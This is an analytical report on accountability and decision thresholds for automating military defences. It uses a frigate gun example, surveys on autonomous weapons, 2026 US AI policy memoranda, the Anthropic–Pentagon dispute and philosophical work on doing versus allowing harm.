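Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability, in which people are judged on how they reason rather than on their results, but those studies were short and used tasks with known answers. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month experiment in which 1,850 people were asked up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They all received the same training and were randomly assigned to be judged only on accuracy, only on the quality of their reasoning, or, in a hybrid group, on both.

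The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and gave them Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The group accountable for outcomes scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the group accountable for process 0.33. However, people in the process group, who had to explain their reasoning, helped other forecasters more.

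These results support outcome accountability for forecasting, where people receive frequent and clear feedback. Forecasters in the outcome group learned their scores about three times a month, whereas a fleet commander may never see a missile attack. The intelligence officers who estimate the chance of an attack are more like the forecasters, because they can make hundreds of smaller predictions that soon prove right or wrong. A navy could therefore hold these officers accountable for accuracy and the commander for using their estimates well.

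### Setting the threshold in advance

Better accountability doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Tetlock and Mellers explain this with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well people can tell threats from non-threats and how much evidence they require before raising an alarm. Two equally skilled operators can make different mistakes because one requires stronger evidence before firing. If accountability does not improve their skill or information, it can only trade off missed threats against false engagements.

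That exchange is still useful if the present mix is wrong, but someone has to say what the right mix is. Tetlock and Mellers recommend that managers tell analysts in advance how they weigh each error, for example by saying they will accept dozens of false alarms to avoid one missed attack. For the frigate, naval headquarters could announce a value of *k* before the patrol. The commander would record *E*, *S* and the reasons for both, and automate if *E* exceeded *k* × *S*. After a loss, reviewers would ask whether the estimates were reasonable when the commander made them.

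Headquarters might prefer to state the rule as a probability of attack. If automatic mode adds one expected helicopter death, as in the first example, and would save an average of 30 sailors per attack, the rule is to automate when the chance of an attack exceeds *k*/30. This is about 3 per cent at *k* = 1 and 10 per cent at *k* = 3. A probability is easier for a commander to apply and for a minister to defend in public, but it makes the value judgment behind it harder to see.

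The main obstacle is that senior officials avoid blame too. A minister who approved *k* = 3 would have agreed in writing to let up to three sailors die to save one person in a helicopter. Even *k* = 1 would look terrible in the news after the deaths of either crew. Officials can avoid this blame by leaving the standard vague and letting the commander interpret it. A published threshold would at least show who had made the judgment, but ministers have little personal reason to publish one.

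The timing of the announcement also matters. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a model in which people who know their audience's views, and have not yet committed themselves, adopt those views because it is easy. Headquarters should therefore announce how it weighs the two errors, but not which mode it hopes to see. Otherwise the commander may adjust the estimates to fit the preferred mode.

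### Counting both kinds of failure

A review board that investigated only false engagements would find 12 helicopter losses in 100 automatic patrols and 2 in 100 manual ones, and would probably recommend manual control. A board that also counted missed intercepts would find 40 missile deaths in automatic mode and 340 in manual mode, and could see that automatic mode had saved lives overall.

Missed intercepts are harder to count, because reviewers must work out whether the gun would have stopped the missile. Officials could gather evidence by running the computer during manual patrols, without control of the gun, and recording each shot it would have taken. Reviewers could use the log to count the helicopters the operators had spared and measure how long they took to approve shots at real threats or at target drones in exercises. They could then credit the operators for correctly holding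 fire, which otherwise goes almost unrecorded.

Fuller counts of failures might change professional judgments more than public ones. McGraw and colleagues found that people ignored an attack's prior likelihood when assigning blame, but jurors in Bernstein's experiment became more lenient when they learned about a computer's errors. The results may differ because jurors can use an error rate to judge whether a careful person could have made the mistake, while a ranking of attacks by likelihood is little help in judging an official's conduct. If so, before anyone dies, a navy should publish how often its gun misidentifies aircraft and how often its operators are too slow.

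Officials might also weigh the two losses more fairly if they had less to fear. McGraw and colleagues suggest giving security officials fixed or lifelong appointments, as judges have, and Leaver's evidence on longer terms supports this. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that people who are too well protected may stop responding to legitimate demands. A navy also has to be able to remove a negligent commander. It could keep that power and still protect the career of a commander whose documented decision met the announced threshold, whichever crew was lost.

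## When does a threat push officials towards automating?

Most of the pressures on the fleet commander described so far favour leaving the gun in manual mode. A vivid threat can reverse them, because people who expect an attack may also expect officials to act, which encourages the action bias seen in goalkeepers. But if an attack has become more likely, automatic mode saves more lives, and an even-handed commander should use it. To an outside observer, that decision looks much the same as one driven by action bias.

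### Public support depends on the scenario

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about fully autonomous weapons. Most opposed them, including most of the military personnel in the survey. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of the question and gave some respondents extra information. Among those given none, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support was higher among respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz also reports, in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

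Carpenter objected on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had tested only reasons to favour the weapons. No scenario included civilian deaths, a malfunction or a greater likelihood of war, although people in the 2013 survey had raised such worries themselves. The dispute was partly legal because Human Rights Watch had argued that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard in the law of war for cases that treaties don't cover. Carpenter thought Horowitz had measured when people will set their conscience aside for practical reasons.

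Horowitz replied that the study tested whether context changes opinions, not what the public conscience demands. Carpenter had already shown that people oppose these weapons by default, so Horowitz looked for conditions that might change their minds. Some respondents did read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Horowitz expected that describing them as worse would increase opposition, and agreed that somebody should test this.

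Horowitz's scenarios raised *E*, the enemy-inflicted deaths that automation would prevent, but did not mention *S*. Someone who weighs all deaths equally would also become more supportive of automation when *E* rises, so the experiment does not show that a threat lowers *k*. The scenarios that Carpenter said were missing would have raised *S*, which mattered a great deal to people in Rosendorf and colleagues' drone experiment. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found in *Morally opposed* that moral conviction is common, but that some people's views depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Much of the opposition is therefore conditional, as Horowitz thought, but it depends partly on the harms that his first experiment left out.

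The effect of rivals is harder to justify as a response to danger. *AI on the Battlefield* reports a survey of 2,500 Americans in which support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. An ally's weapons do not put Americans in danger. Perhaps people took the news as a sign that the weapons work, or that they have become normal. Even a rival's weapons raise *E* only if they make attacks faster, more likely or more numerous. The frigate has a reason to automate if an enemy buys swarming missiles, but not if the enemy buys an automatic gun for its own ships.

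People who fear AI may still want armed forces to use it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force received the least support in every country. But people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses overall, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia more also tended to be more supportive. These are only correlations, but they give officials little reason to expect public fear of AI to restrain them.

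### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for what the government now calls the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The orders that followed required the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to measure how quickly seven "pace-setting" projects deploy their systems, and to report on them to the deputy secretary every month. The same office would rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" received authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" included testing and certification as well as contracting and hiring. In a speech that month, he said the department now treats such barriers as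 "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

These orders make delay a failure that superiors can measure. Outsiders can rarely tell whether manual mode has led to deaths, but under the memorandum a project leader who delays deployment to run more tests looks bad in the next monthly report, before anyone has died. If the tests prevent a false engagement two years later, the project leader will get no credit for it in any report.

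A speed metric cannot distinguish a wasteful delay from a useful one. Suppose the navy has just developed an automatic mode for the frigate's gun, and three more months of testing would halve the added danger to helicopters. In the example where an attack is likely, waiting adds two expected deaths, because the ship spends another patrol in manual mode. The testing then prevents half an expected death on each later patrol, so it makes up for the delay after four patrols, or a year. In the ceasefire example, manual mode is the better choice anyway, so waiting adds no expected deaths, while using the untested mode adds one per patrol. The monthly report would record the same three-month delay in both cases.

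Hegseth's claim that one risk outweighs the other amounts to saying that *E* is greater than *k* × *S*, but Hegseth gave no figure for any of the three. A reader cannot tell whether Hegseth thinks that rivals are very dangerous, that AI errors are rare, or that such errors matter less than losses to an enemy. The claim also covers very different systems, and an error in a memo is hardly comparable to an error in a strike. One of the seven projects gives AI models to three million staff, and another concerns AI for battle management, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

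Hegseth also did not define "alignment". Researchers generally use the word for how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. On that reading, a badly aligned weapon might attack the wrong people. But elsewhere in the memorandum Hegseth objected to "ideological 'tuning'" and to companies' limits on lawful military use, so he might also consider a model badly aligned if it refuses an order. The first kind of failure adds self-inflicted losses and the second adds enemy-inflicted ones, so a commander would need to know which kind to accept.

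One reasonable defence of the memorandum is that a strategy for a whole department sets a direction, and the estimates for each weapon belong in other documents, some of them secret. Another is that Pentagon reviewers may have been delaying too long, like the accountable participants in Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment. If they had been acting as though *k* were 4, pressure for speed could bring them closer to 1. But it could also push them well below 1, and metrics that record only speed would not show this. Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", which could count errors if the officials who design the measures choose to include them.

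Hegseth also wanted the Pentagon to learn by giving AI to operators and gathering feedback within days. This works for software that people use all the time, but the most informative feedback about the frigate gun's errors would come from the gun destroying a helicopter.

### The missile question

The memorandum's argument about speed had already come up in early December 2025, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was privately negotiating contract terms with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic did not allow its Claude AI models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and its models could stop them.

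The two sides disagree about the answer. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration who said Amodei had told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract the company proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Nobody has published a recording or transcript that would settle the dispute.

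Michael told a longer version on a podcast a few months later, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes his scenario, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, but an autonomous response would carry little risk "because it's in space". He also described a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep on their base, and asked who could object to it.

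By both Michael's and Anthropic's accounts, Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence, at least by the later stages of the talks. Michael recalled that Anthropic offered one exception for the missile and another for a drone swarm. He rejected them, saying that "exceptions doesn't work" because nobody could predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. The Pentagon then insisted on "all lawful use". The two sides disagreed about the default. A contract that prohibits autonomous weapons except in listed cases could prevent their use against an attack that nobody listed, while one that permits every lawful use could allow a lawful but unreliable use that nobody thought to rule out. The frigate's manual and automatic modes differ in the same way.

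Anthropic's stated objection concerned reliability. On 26 February 2026, Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and cannot exercise the judgment that professional troops do (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). This is a claim about *S*, not *k*, so a person who weighs every death equally could make it. Better models could make it out of date. Amodei did not give an error rate, so the objection is no easier to check than Hegseth's claim about speed.

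Each side emphasised a different loss. In Michael's scenario, a missile is seconds away from killing people at home, and shooting it down endangers nobody. Asking a company for permission during those 90 seconds would be a disastrous omission, which is why the disputed answer was so damaging to Anthropic. The scenario has the same weakness that Carpenter saw in Horowitz's, because it makes *E* enormous and assumes that *S* is close to zero. Amodei's statement emphasises a machine that kills without judgment and leaves out the people who die while a person is still deciding. Each side also had an interest in what it emphasised. Michael wanted the Pentagon to be free to use what it buys, and Anthropic wanted to keep the limits it had written into its contracts.

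### How interception differs from other uses

Michael had a strong case on missile defence. Navies have had automatic guns for decades, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already makes an exception for such defences. These defences did not depend on a model like Claude. The dispute was therefore about whether agreement on intercepting missiles should extend to other weapons and to a new kind of software.

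| Use | Who sets the pace | What the system might hit by mistake | Effect of waiting for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor against a missile in space | The enemy | A satellite or, rarely, a crewed spacecraft | Probably no defence |
| Laser guarding a base against drones | The enemy | Friendly or civilian aircraft nearby | Tolerable for one slow drone, perhaps not for a swarm |
| Armed drones searching a city for fighters | Mostly the attacker | Civilians, friendly troops or people who are surrendering | Fewer attacks, with more time to check each one |

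The pace of the threat matters most. When a missile approaches, the enemy sets how long the defender has to decide. An army searching a city can usually wait, and if it does, it often risks losing an opportunity rather than a life. Sometimes it can't wait, as when fighters in the city are about to fire on troops, but a missile that arrives in 90 seconds is poor evidence of what most such searches require.

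Air defence also takes place in different surroundings from ground combat. ARI's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts a serious case for autonomy in military systems but distinguishes "constrained air-defense envelopes" from ground operations and cities. A missile's speed and path identify it fairly well, but an armed fighter and a frightened civilian can look alike. The report also points out that engineers train the newer software instead of programming it, so nobody can reliably predict how it will behave in conditions unlike its training.

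The danger from a false engagement varies even among interception systems. It is greater in Michael's example of the sleeping soldiers than the space example suggests, because bases have their own aircraft and some lie near civilian airports. The Patriot, also a missile defence, killed three allied airmen in 2003. Space has far less traffic, but a mistake there could destroy another country's satellite, and that country might take it for the start of a war. The deaths from such a war would belong in *S* too, however unlikely they are.

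### From the June memorandum to the September hearing

President Trump set out a fuller standard on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance even outside the conditions it was meant for. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards given objectives, comes closest to what Hegseth left undefined in January.

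The definition of reliability treats a gun that ignores a missile and a gun that destroys a helicopter as having equally failed to perform as required, so a commander cannot use it to decide which failure to risk. Trump set no acceptable rate for either failure, though the memorandum ordered agencies to develop standard testing methods within 120 days. Its section on accountability makes commanders answerable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but does not mention mistaken attacks.

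Commentators disagree about how the memorandum balances speed and caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. In it, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Horowitz sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy, but doubts whether people will trust the Trump White House to carry it out.

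Some evidence about the means of verification came in October. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit for Congress, examined the Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI", whose stated purpose includes speeding up adoption by giving people grounds to trust the systems. GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

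- six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations;
- four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines;
- three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The first figure may be a good sign, since careful teams look for risks. The ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 under way, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines are also not binding. The third figure is more troubling, because a department that does not monitor a system cannot learn its error rate. The division that promotes the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The shortage probably began before Hegseth's memorandum, which had come out only weeks earlier, but GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and responsibilities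 but had not carried them out by 22 October.

Hegseth applied the January approach to a defensive weapon. In a directive dated 28 September, he told reviewers to treat any delay in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. He issued a corrected copy in November.

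Treating delay as a risk is correct but incomplete. A base without a working defence can lose people to drones, and a reviewer with omission bias would overlook those deaths. The directive's single task force should help reviewers whatever their *k*, because it will keep technical data, shared hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so they need not repeat others' work. But the directive covers bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where attacks are rarer than in a war zone and civilian aircraft are common. A mistaken approval there is also an operational risk, and a reviewer whose superiors ask only about delays has little reason to treat it as one.

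Critics at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not ensure control when AI leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for the hearing, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

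The warning's implications depend on who sets the pace. Commanders choosing targets for their own army's strikes can slow down until approval is meaningful again, but the frigate's operator cannot slow a missile. If approval on the frigate is only a formality, switching to automatic mode adds few false engagements, so *S* is small. The critics' point, applied to interception, can then become an argument for automating.

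### A greater threat or a lower *k*?

Suppose a frigate's gun is in manual mode, with *E* = 1 and *S* = 2 as in the ceasefire example. New intelligence raises the chance of an attack from one in thirty to one in ten. *E* rises to 3, and an even-handed commander switches to automatic, which prevents one expected death. On another frigate the intelligence has not changed, but the commander has just watched footage of a burning warship and now minds a self-inflicted death only 0.4 times as much as an enemy-inflicted one. This commander also switches to automatic, because 1 is greater than 0.4 × 2, but the switch adds one expected death. Both commanders might say they switched because the threat had grown.

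The two commanders' later behaviour could distinguish them. If the chance of an attack falls back to one in thirty, the first returns to manual mode and the second does not. Officials whose estimates have changed should also be able to name the evidence that changed them, and should become more willing to automate only the tasks that the new threat affects. A faster missile, for example, justifies less human checking of the frigate's defences but not of drones that search a city.

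Hegseth's memorandum complicates this test by telling officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". This can have the same effect as a lower *k*, although it provides no new evidence and does not openly change the weight. A commander who believes that the chance of an attack is one in thirty, but calculates as though it were one in ten, triples *E* and so behaves like someone with *k* = 1/3. Assuming war may still be sensible for equipment that takes years to build, since a navy cannot wait for a war before it buys a gun. American ships were firing missiles at Iran seven weeks after Hegseth signed the memorandum. But the assumption is a poor rule for choosing the gun's mode, because a commander can change the mode as soon as the evidence changes.

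Honest estimates can also become skewed over time. Officials hear about enemy attacks immediately, and each one gives them a reason to revise *E*. They can revise *S* only if somebody monitors the system and reports its mistakes and near misses, and three of GAO's ten officials could not confirm that this would happen. Without that monitoring, officials will keep raising their estimate of the threat while their estimate of the machine's errors stays where the developers first set it. They will then automate too much even if they weigh every death equally.

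## Is it a mistake to judge the two kinds of loss differently?

So far, this report has used a commander with *k* = 1 as the standard for recognising bias in other commanders. But someone with a higher or lower *k* could reply that one kind of death really matters more than the other. Experiments cannot settle this, because they measure how people weigh deaths, not how they should.

### The case for equal weight

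A sailor who dies from an enemy missile and an aviator who dies from the frigate's own gun have lost the same thing. Suppose forty people will serve on the frigate and ten in the helicopter, and none of the fifty yet knows which they will be assigned to. In the example where an attack is likely, each has a 7.2 per cent chance of dying if the gun is in manual mode and 3.2 per cent if it is in automatic mode. All fifty therefore have reason to prefer automatic mode, but a commander with *k* above 3 would choose manual.

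A further argument is that governments cannot excuse a death by saying that they did nothing. The American legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) made this argument about the death penalty in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* They supposed that each execution prevents 18 murders, an estimate from a study of American counties. Other researchers dispute such findings, and in one set of data the effect was much weaker when Texas was excluded, but the moral argument only requires supposing that executions prevent murders.

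Opponents of the death penalty often object that the state carries out executions but only fails to prevent murders. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that a state always has some policy on murder, so keeping an old law without the death penalty is as much a choice as passing a new law with it. If executions do save lives, more people die when the state keeps the old law.

The navy likewise has to choose a mode for the gun. If the frigate leaves port in manual mode because ships always have, the navy has still chosen a policy under which more missiles get through. Sunstein and Vermeule allow that private individuals may have reasons to treat acts and omissions differently, since people who do harm usually have worse characters than people who fail to help, and a duty to help everybody would leave little freedom. But an official cannot complain of lost freedom when citizens ask for protection, and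 the official's character is irrelevant to which policy to adopt.

Carol Steiker, another legal scholar, replied in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* with *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (2005). She accepted that governments have special moral duties but denied that this makes an execution equivalent to a murder the state failed to deter. The state kills purposefully when it executes someone, while its failure to deter a murderer is at worst reckless or knowing. Punishment can also be unjust in ways that other killing cannot, for example by being disproportionate to the crime. Steiker added that the argument she was answering has no obvious limit, since it could require punishments more brutal than death, or harm to an offender's innocent relatives, if these saved enough lives. *Killing in Good Conscience*, an article in the *New Criminal Law Review*, makes a similar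 objection.

These objections are much weaker in the frigate case. Choosing a gun's mode is closer to regulation than to punishment, and Steiker objects to extending the argument from regulation to punishment, not to the premise about government. The navy intends neither to kill the helicopter's crew nor to let the missile through, so the distinction between purposeful and other killing gives no reason to weigh the two kinds of death differently. Steiker's worry about a stopping point still sets a limit. Equal weights can justify accepting a risk of hitting a helicopter by mistake, but not shooting one down on purpose because it is blocking the gun's line of fire.

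### Doing harm and allowing it

The fifty people will eventually learn their postings. Automatic mode then cuts each sailor's risk of death from 8.5 to 1 per cent and raises each aviator's from 2 to 12 per cent. The aviators could complain that the commander has put them in more danger to make other people safer.

Many philosophers would take this complaint seriously because they think doing harm needs more justification than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Philippa Foot distinguished the two by how a person relates to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to it or not stopping it when they could. Doing harm violates a right against interference (a negative right), while allowing harm violates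 at most a right to help (a positive right), and Foot thought negative rights were generally stronger. On this account, the gun starts the sequence that kills the aviators, while an operator who is too slow fails to stop a sequence that the enemy started.

Warren Quinn tried to explain why negative rights should be stronger than positive ones. If other people may kill someone whenever they stand to gain more than that person loses, the person's body seems to belong to the community rather than to them. A commander with *k* = 1 could be accused of treating the aviators' bodies as common property.

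Quinn's view gives less support to unequal accountability than one might expect. He thought that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but not that it is worse in itself. His example was the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override this right more easily than a neighbour can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. Quinn thought that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how hard the right is to override. So a commander might use a *k* above 1 when choosing the gun's mode, but an inquiry should not blame an unjustified false engagement more than an equally unjustified failure to stop a missile. The meta-analysis of omission bias found almost the reverse, with a stronger bias in judgments of blame than in decisions.

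Neither philosopher proposed a number, but a famous puzzle suggests a range. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may divert it. Frances Kamm points out that with five people on each track, the bystander clearly must not divert it. If we read these judgments as weights, *k* is above 1 and no higher than 5. Within that range, some commanders would automate when *E* = 3 and *S* = 1, and others would not. The judgments are also open to doubt, since Judith Jarvis Thomson, who added the bystander to the puzzle, decided 22 years later that diverting the trolley is wrong.

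Machines make it harder to say who is doing harm. Quinn imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes somebody tied to the track, but lets it run in order to reach a destination. He counted this as killing, because the train's motion serves the passenger's purpose. A sailor who watches an automatic gun fire at a helicopter and does not stop it seems to be in a similar position, since the gun's firing serves the navy's purpose.

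Switching a defence off is also hard to classify, because it removes protection without attacking anyone. Jeff McMahan holds that withdrawing protection counts as merely allowing harm only if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and the protection either needs continuing effort or is not yet in operation. A navy that returns its own gun to manual mode before any missile appears would normally meet these conditions. The officer who shut down part of the *Hanit*'s defences without permission arguably did not, because the navy had provided them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Fiona Woollard's view that applying the distinction between doing and allowing harm to people who design and use machines depends partly on conventions that do not yet exist.

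### Does the distinction survive a duty to protect?

A commander's failure to act differs from a bystander's. Sunstein and Vermeule note that an omission can count as an action when someone has a duty to act, especially if that person created the danger. The navy has such a duty to its sailors, and it sent them into range of the missiles.

Kamm gives two reasons why letting someone die can be more acceptable than killing. The victim loses only life that depended on the other person's help, and giving that help would have imposed on the other person. Neither reason applies well to the commander. The sailors would not have needed help if the navy had kept them in port, and changing the gun's mode requires no personal sacrifice from the commander.

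A duty to protect does not remove the distinction altogether. Kamm imagines a driver taking five people to hospital for anti-venom they need, and says the driver must not run over a person blocking the road. The answer would hardly change if this were an ambulance driver with a duty to all five. But we let ambulance drivers speed, although it slightly raises the risk to everyone else on the road, partly because other road users may need an ambulance themselves one day. A commander who sets a gun to automatic is imposing the same kind of risk.

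The aviators are much like those road users. They belong to the same force as the sailors, may depend on the frigate for protection or a place to land, and have as strong a claim on the commander. The argument for giving their deaths extra weight is therefore fairly weak. Passengers on a foreign airliner do not benefit from the gun, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm keeps most of its moral importance in their case.

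### Is betrayal aversion reasonable?

The people who rejected the safer airbag might also have had a good reason, though Sunstein thought they had made a mistake. He argued that it is sensible to punish people who betray a trust, but a mistake to apply that rule to a device when doing so makes people less safe.

Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, replied that an airbag that kills someone does harm beyond the death itself. The victim's family and friends may stop trusting car manufacturers and safety agencies, and other people may feel more vulnerable. In one of their experiments, people's negative feelings about a deadly airbag seemed to come from a sense that the social order was breaking down. Koehler and Gershoff agreed that it would be unreasonable to accept any amount of extra risk to avoid betrayal, but thought that accepting some might not be.

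Sunstein called this circular, because a fatal airbag has these effects only if people are already averse to betrayal. He added that a car buyer would have to be perfectly altruistic to accept a greater risk of death for the sake of other people's trust.

The charge of circularity is weaker against an official than against a car buyer. A commander has to deal with mistrust whether or not it is reasonable. If pilots stop trusting the fleet's guns and fly longer routes within range of the enemy, some may be shot down. But the commander can add those deaths to the estimates without changing *k*. Fear and distress that kill nobody are a separate harm, and they arise from either choice, since sailors may feel betrayed if they learn that their ship's automatic defence was left off.

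Even a generous allowance for lost trust could hardly justify the choices in the airbag experiment. Anyone who rejected the safer airbag had a *k* above 100, so to justify that choice, the damage from one death by airbag, beyond the death itself, would have to be as bad as 99 other deaths.

### Counting each reason once

Several practical reasons for treating the losses differently are predictions about what will happen next. We can test such a reason by assuming that *E* and *S* already include every death it predicts. If there is still a ground for treating one death as worse than another, the reason supports a different *k*; otherwise, it belongs in the estimates.

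Counting the same reason in both *E* and *k* can reverse a decision. Suppose that for each person the gun wrongly kills, 1.2 sailors die later because other gun crews hesitate. In the example where an attack is likely, the commander can subtract these deaths from *E*, leaving 1.8 to compare with an *S* of 1. The commander could instead leave *E* at 3 and raise *k* to 2.2, which means comparing 3 with 2.2. Either method favours automatic mode by 0.8 expected deaths. A commander who does both compares 1.8 with 2.2 and keeps manual control, which results in 0.8 more expected deaths.

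Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they would rather acquit several guilty people than convict one innocent person. Sunstein and Vermeule think one can defend this rule simply by arguing that false convictions have much worse consequences for society than false acquittals. The rule doesn't show that a state's acts matter more than its omissions, because an acquittal is also an act of the state. A defender might similarly accept several missed threats to avoid one false engagement, without thinking that any death counts for more than another.

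**Control.** A defender has more control over its own gun than over the enemy, which is a good reason to spend money on improving the gun and so lower *S*. But it doesn't justify changing *k*, because the commander's choice of mode affects both kinds of death.

**Improvement through blame.** Blaming the navy for a false engagement may lead it to correct the gun, while blaming the enemy for a missile rarely leads to fewer missiles. But blame can also improve a defence that failed to fire. After the missed missiles of 1991, the Pentagon spent billions of dollars on the Patriot. If blame prevents later errors, the estimates for future patrols should include the lives it saves. A mistake the navy learns from has better consequences than one it learns nothing from, so this reason does not make a false engagement worse.

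**Human judgment.** In 2009 Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of Rangers in Afghanistan, authorised them to fire at what proved to be the wrong location, and they wounded two other Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) nevertheless argues that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, because machines calculate but do not judge. This is mainly a claim about how often machines will err, so it belongs in *S*. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean and in structured airspace. A strait full of helicopters is more confusing than the open ocean but much simpler than a street battle.

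Ramos immediately told a superior that the decision and the responsibility were his own. When a machine errs, there may be nobody who can truthfully say this, which leaves an accountability gap. That gap is a harm beyond the deaths themselves, so it passes the test for weighing the two kinds of loss differently. But a gun that fails to fire can leave the same gap, and few families would accept several deaths so that someone could answer for one death.

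**Shared faults.** A software fault may be present on every ship with the same gun, whereas a tired operator endangers only one. Suppose twenty ships each have a 5 per cent chance of shooting down a ten-person helicopter. The expected loss is ten lives whether the guns fail independently or a shared fault makes them all fail. But the shared fault creates a 5 per cent chance of losing 200 people at once. If a loss on that scale would leave the fleet unable to rescue or supply anyone, the estimates should include the resulting deaths. The navy might also switch off the other guns after the first accident, which would reduce *S*. Shared faults can also stop guns from firing, as the Patriot's clock error did, so they affect *E* as well.

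Airline passengers have not agreed to take part in a war. Sailors and military aviators have usually accepted some danger as part of their work, although conscripts may have had little choice. This difference is a valid reason to give passengers' deaths extra weight, because the unfairness remains even after we count every death. But it depends on who dies, so passengers killed by an enemy missile would deserve the same extra weight.

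If a false engagement might bring another country into the war, *S* already includes the expected deaths from that, so they are no reason to raise *k*. A missile that sinks the frigate could also widen the war, and *E* should include any resulting deaths that automatic mode would prevent.

### Reasons to count enemy-inflicted deaths more

An enemy can learn from a successful attack. If its missiles hit a ship, it may buy more of them, copy the tactics or expect less resistance next time. Stopping an attack may therefore prevent later ones, while sparing a helicopter that strays in front of the gun does not. Some people would see this difference as a reason for a *k* below 1.

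Deterrence belongs in *E* by the test for double counting. In the example where an attack is likely, automatic mode lowers the chance of a missile hit by 7.5 percentage points. If each hit would encourage further attacks that kill another 20 sailors, *E* rises from 3 to 4.5. In the ceasefire example, *E* rises from 1 to 1.5, which is still below the *S* of 2, so an even-handed commander keeps manual control. The enemy can also learn from the gun's mistakes. It might send decoys along the helicopters' route to provoke false engagements, and the deaths this causes belong in *S*.

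Two other reasons would support a lower *k* even after the commander has counted every consequence. The first is that an enemy missile may be a deliberate wrong, and Sunstein and Vermeule point out that someone who cares about rights violations has to count those by private murderers as well as those by the state. This argument is stronger for an unlawful attack on a hospital ship than for one on a warship in an ordinary war, where the sailors on both sides are legitimate targets.

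The other is a special duty to one's own people. It may justify rescuing one's own sailors before strangers, but it is a weaker excuse for endangering strangers. Similarly, a parent may feed their own child first, but may not take another child's food to do so.

### A gun that may hit its own pilots, or an airliner

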